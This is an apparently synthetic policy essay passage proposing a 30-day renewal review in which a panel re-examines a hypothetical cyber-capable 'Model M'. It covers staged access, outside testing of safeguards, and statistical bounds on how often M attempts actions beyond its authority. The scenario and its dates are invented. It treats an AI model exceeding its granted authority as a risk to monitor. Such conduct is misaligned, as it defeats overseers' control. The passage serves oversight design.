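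Companies already use staged access as a further safeguard. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing, and that OpenAI offers it only to approved security customers. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards against cyber and biological misuse and is available only to verified organisations. A panel would need to make a separate finding for each version, though it could use the same capability tests for both.

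Each stage can also supply evidence for the next. Suppose M's 150 organisations each give it 20 long tasks every working day from 28 April to 15 June, for a total of 105,000. If M never exceeds its authority, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about one in 35,000, compared with about one in 330 from the 1,000 tasks in the file. This bound depends on the usual assumptions, including that the monitoring would have noticed every failure. The organisations are also all network defenders, so their tasks are weak evidence of what the public would ask M to do. The panel could next admit 1,500 organisations of more varied kinds.

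### Thirty days for Model M

To renew the finding before it expires, the panel needs a much shorter procedure than its first one. Thirty days is practical and is also the longest early-access period that Executive Order 14409 provides for. The review below starts only a week after the final text of the first statement appears. All the dates are invented.

| Day | Date in 2027 | Work |
|---|---|---|
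| 1 | 16 June | The developer files a list of every change since March, its incident records and a count of repaired flaws. The drafting group updates the list of rival tools. |
| 2–15 | 17–30 June | Outside testers attack the safeguards, run 300 new long tasks and test anything that has changed. |
| 16–20 | 1–5 July | The testers report. An outside reviewer writes the case against renewal. |
| 21–26 | 6–11 July | Members read the file and rate each answer privately. |
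| 27–28 | 12–13 July | The panel holds a one-day online hearing, deliberates and votes. |
| 30 | 15 July | The panel publishes its decision, and the old finding expires. |

The schedule allows ten working days for testing, half of what the panel required for the first review. With only 300 long tasks, finding no unauthorised attempts would put the upper bound on M's rate of such attempts at 1% instead of 0.3%. The customers' logs partly make up for the smaller sample, but only for the kind of work that defenders do.

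There is no time to repeat the trial of attacks, which needed 1,500 volunteers. By July the best rival model may be better than the one in the trial, and if so, M's advantage over it has probably shrunk. The fixed comparison with the tools of 1 January 2026 is more worrying, because M passed it by less than a point and any improvement in M's tools since March could have erased that margin. The panel would have to rely on the old result or ask for a small trial whose margin of error would be too wide to be conclusive.

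The public loses its two weeks to comment on the questions, which stay the same unless a trigger has shown one to be wrong. Some dangers are also too slow for any 30-day review to find. For example, an organisation may gradually stop checking M's work, or a thief may keep a stolen login for months before using it.

Because of these gaps, a short review should only be able to renew or narrow the finding. Admitting more organisations, or the public, should require a full review with a new trial. The panel should also hold a full review after two consecutive short ones, so that it doesn't keep renewing M based on a trial from early 2027. If the panel misses the deadline, the finding lapses. The developer then opens no new accounts, and the 150 organisations have 14 days to move their work elsewhere.

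If the testers finish on 30 June and the doubling time is still four months, the renewed finding lasts until 30 October. The members would then spend more than a quarter of their time between July and October on a model they had already reviewed. M's developer may also have a successor ready by then. OpenAI took 75 days to get from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, so a panel could easily be renewing its finding on one model while examining the next. Thirteen people with other jobs can't do both for long. The organisers will need a pool of perhaps 40 trained members. For each full review, they would draw a new panel of 13 from the pool, including a few members of the previous panel who know the file.
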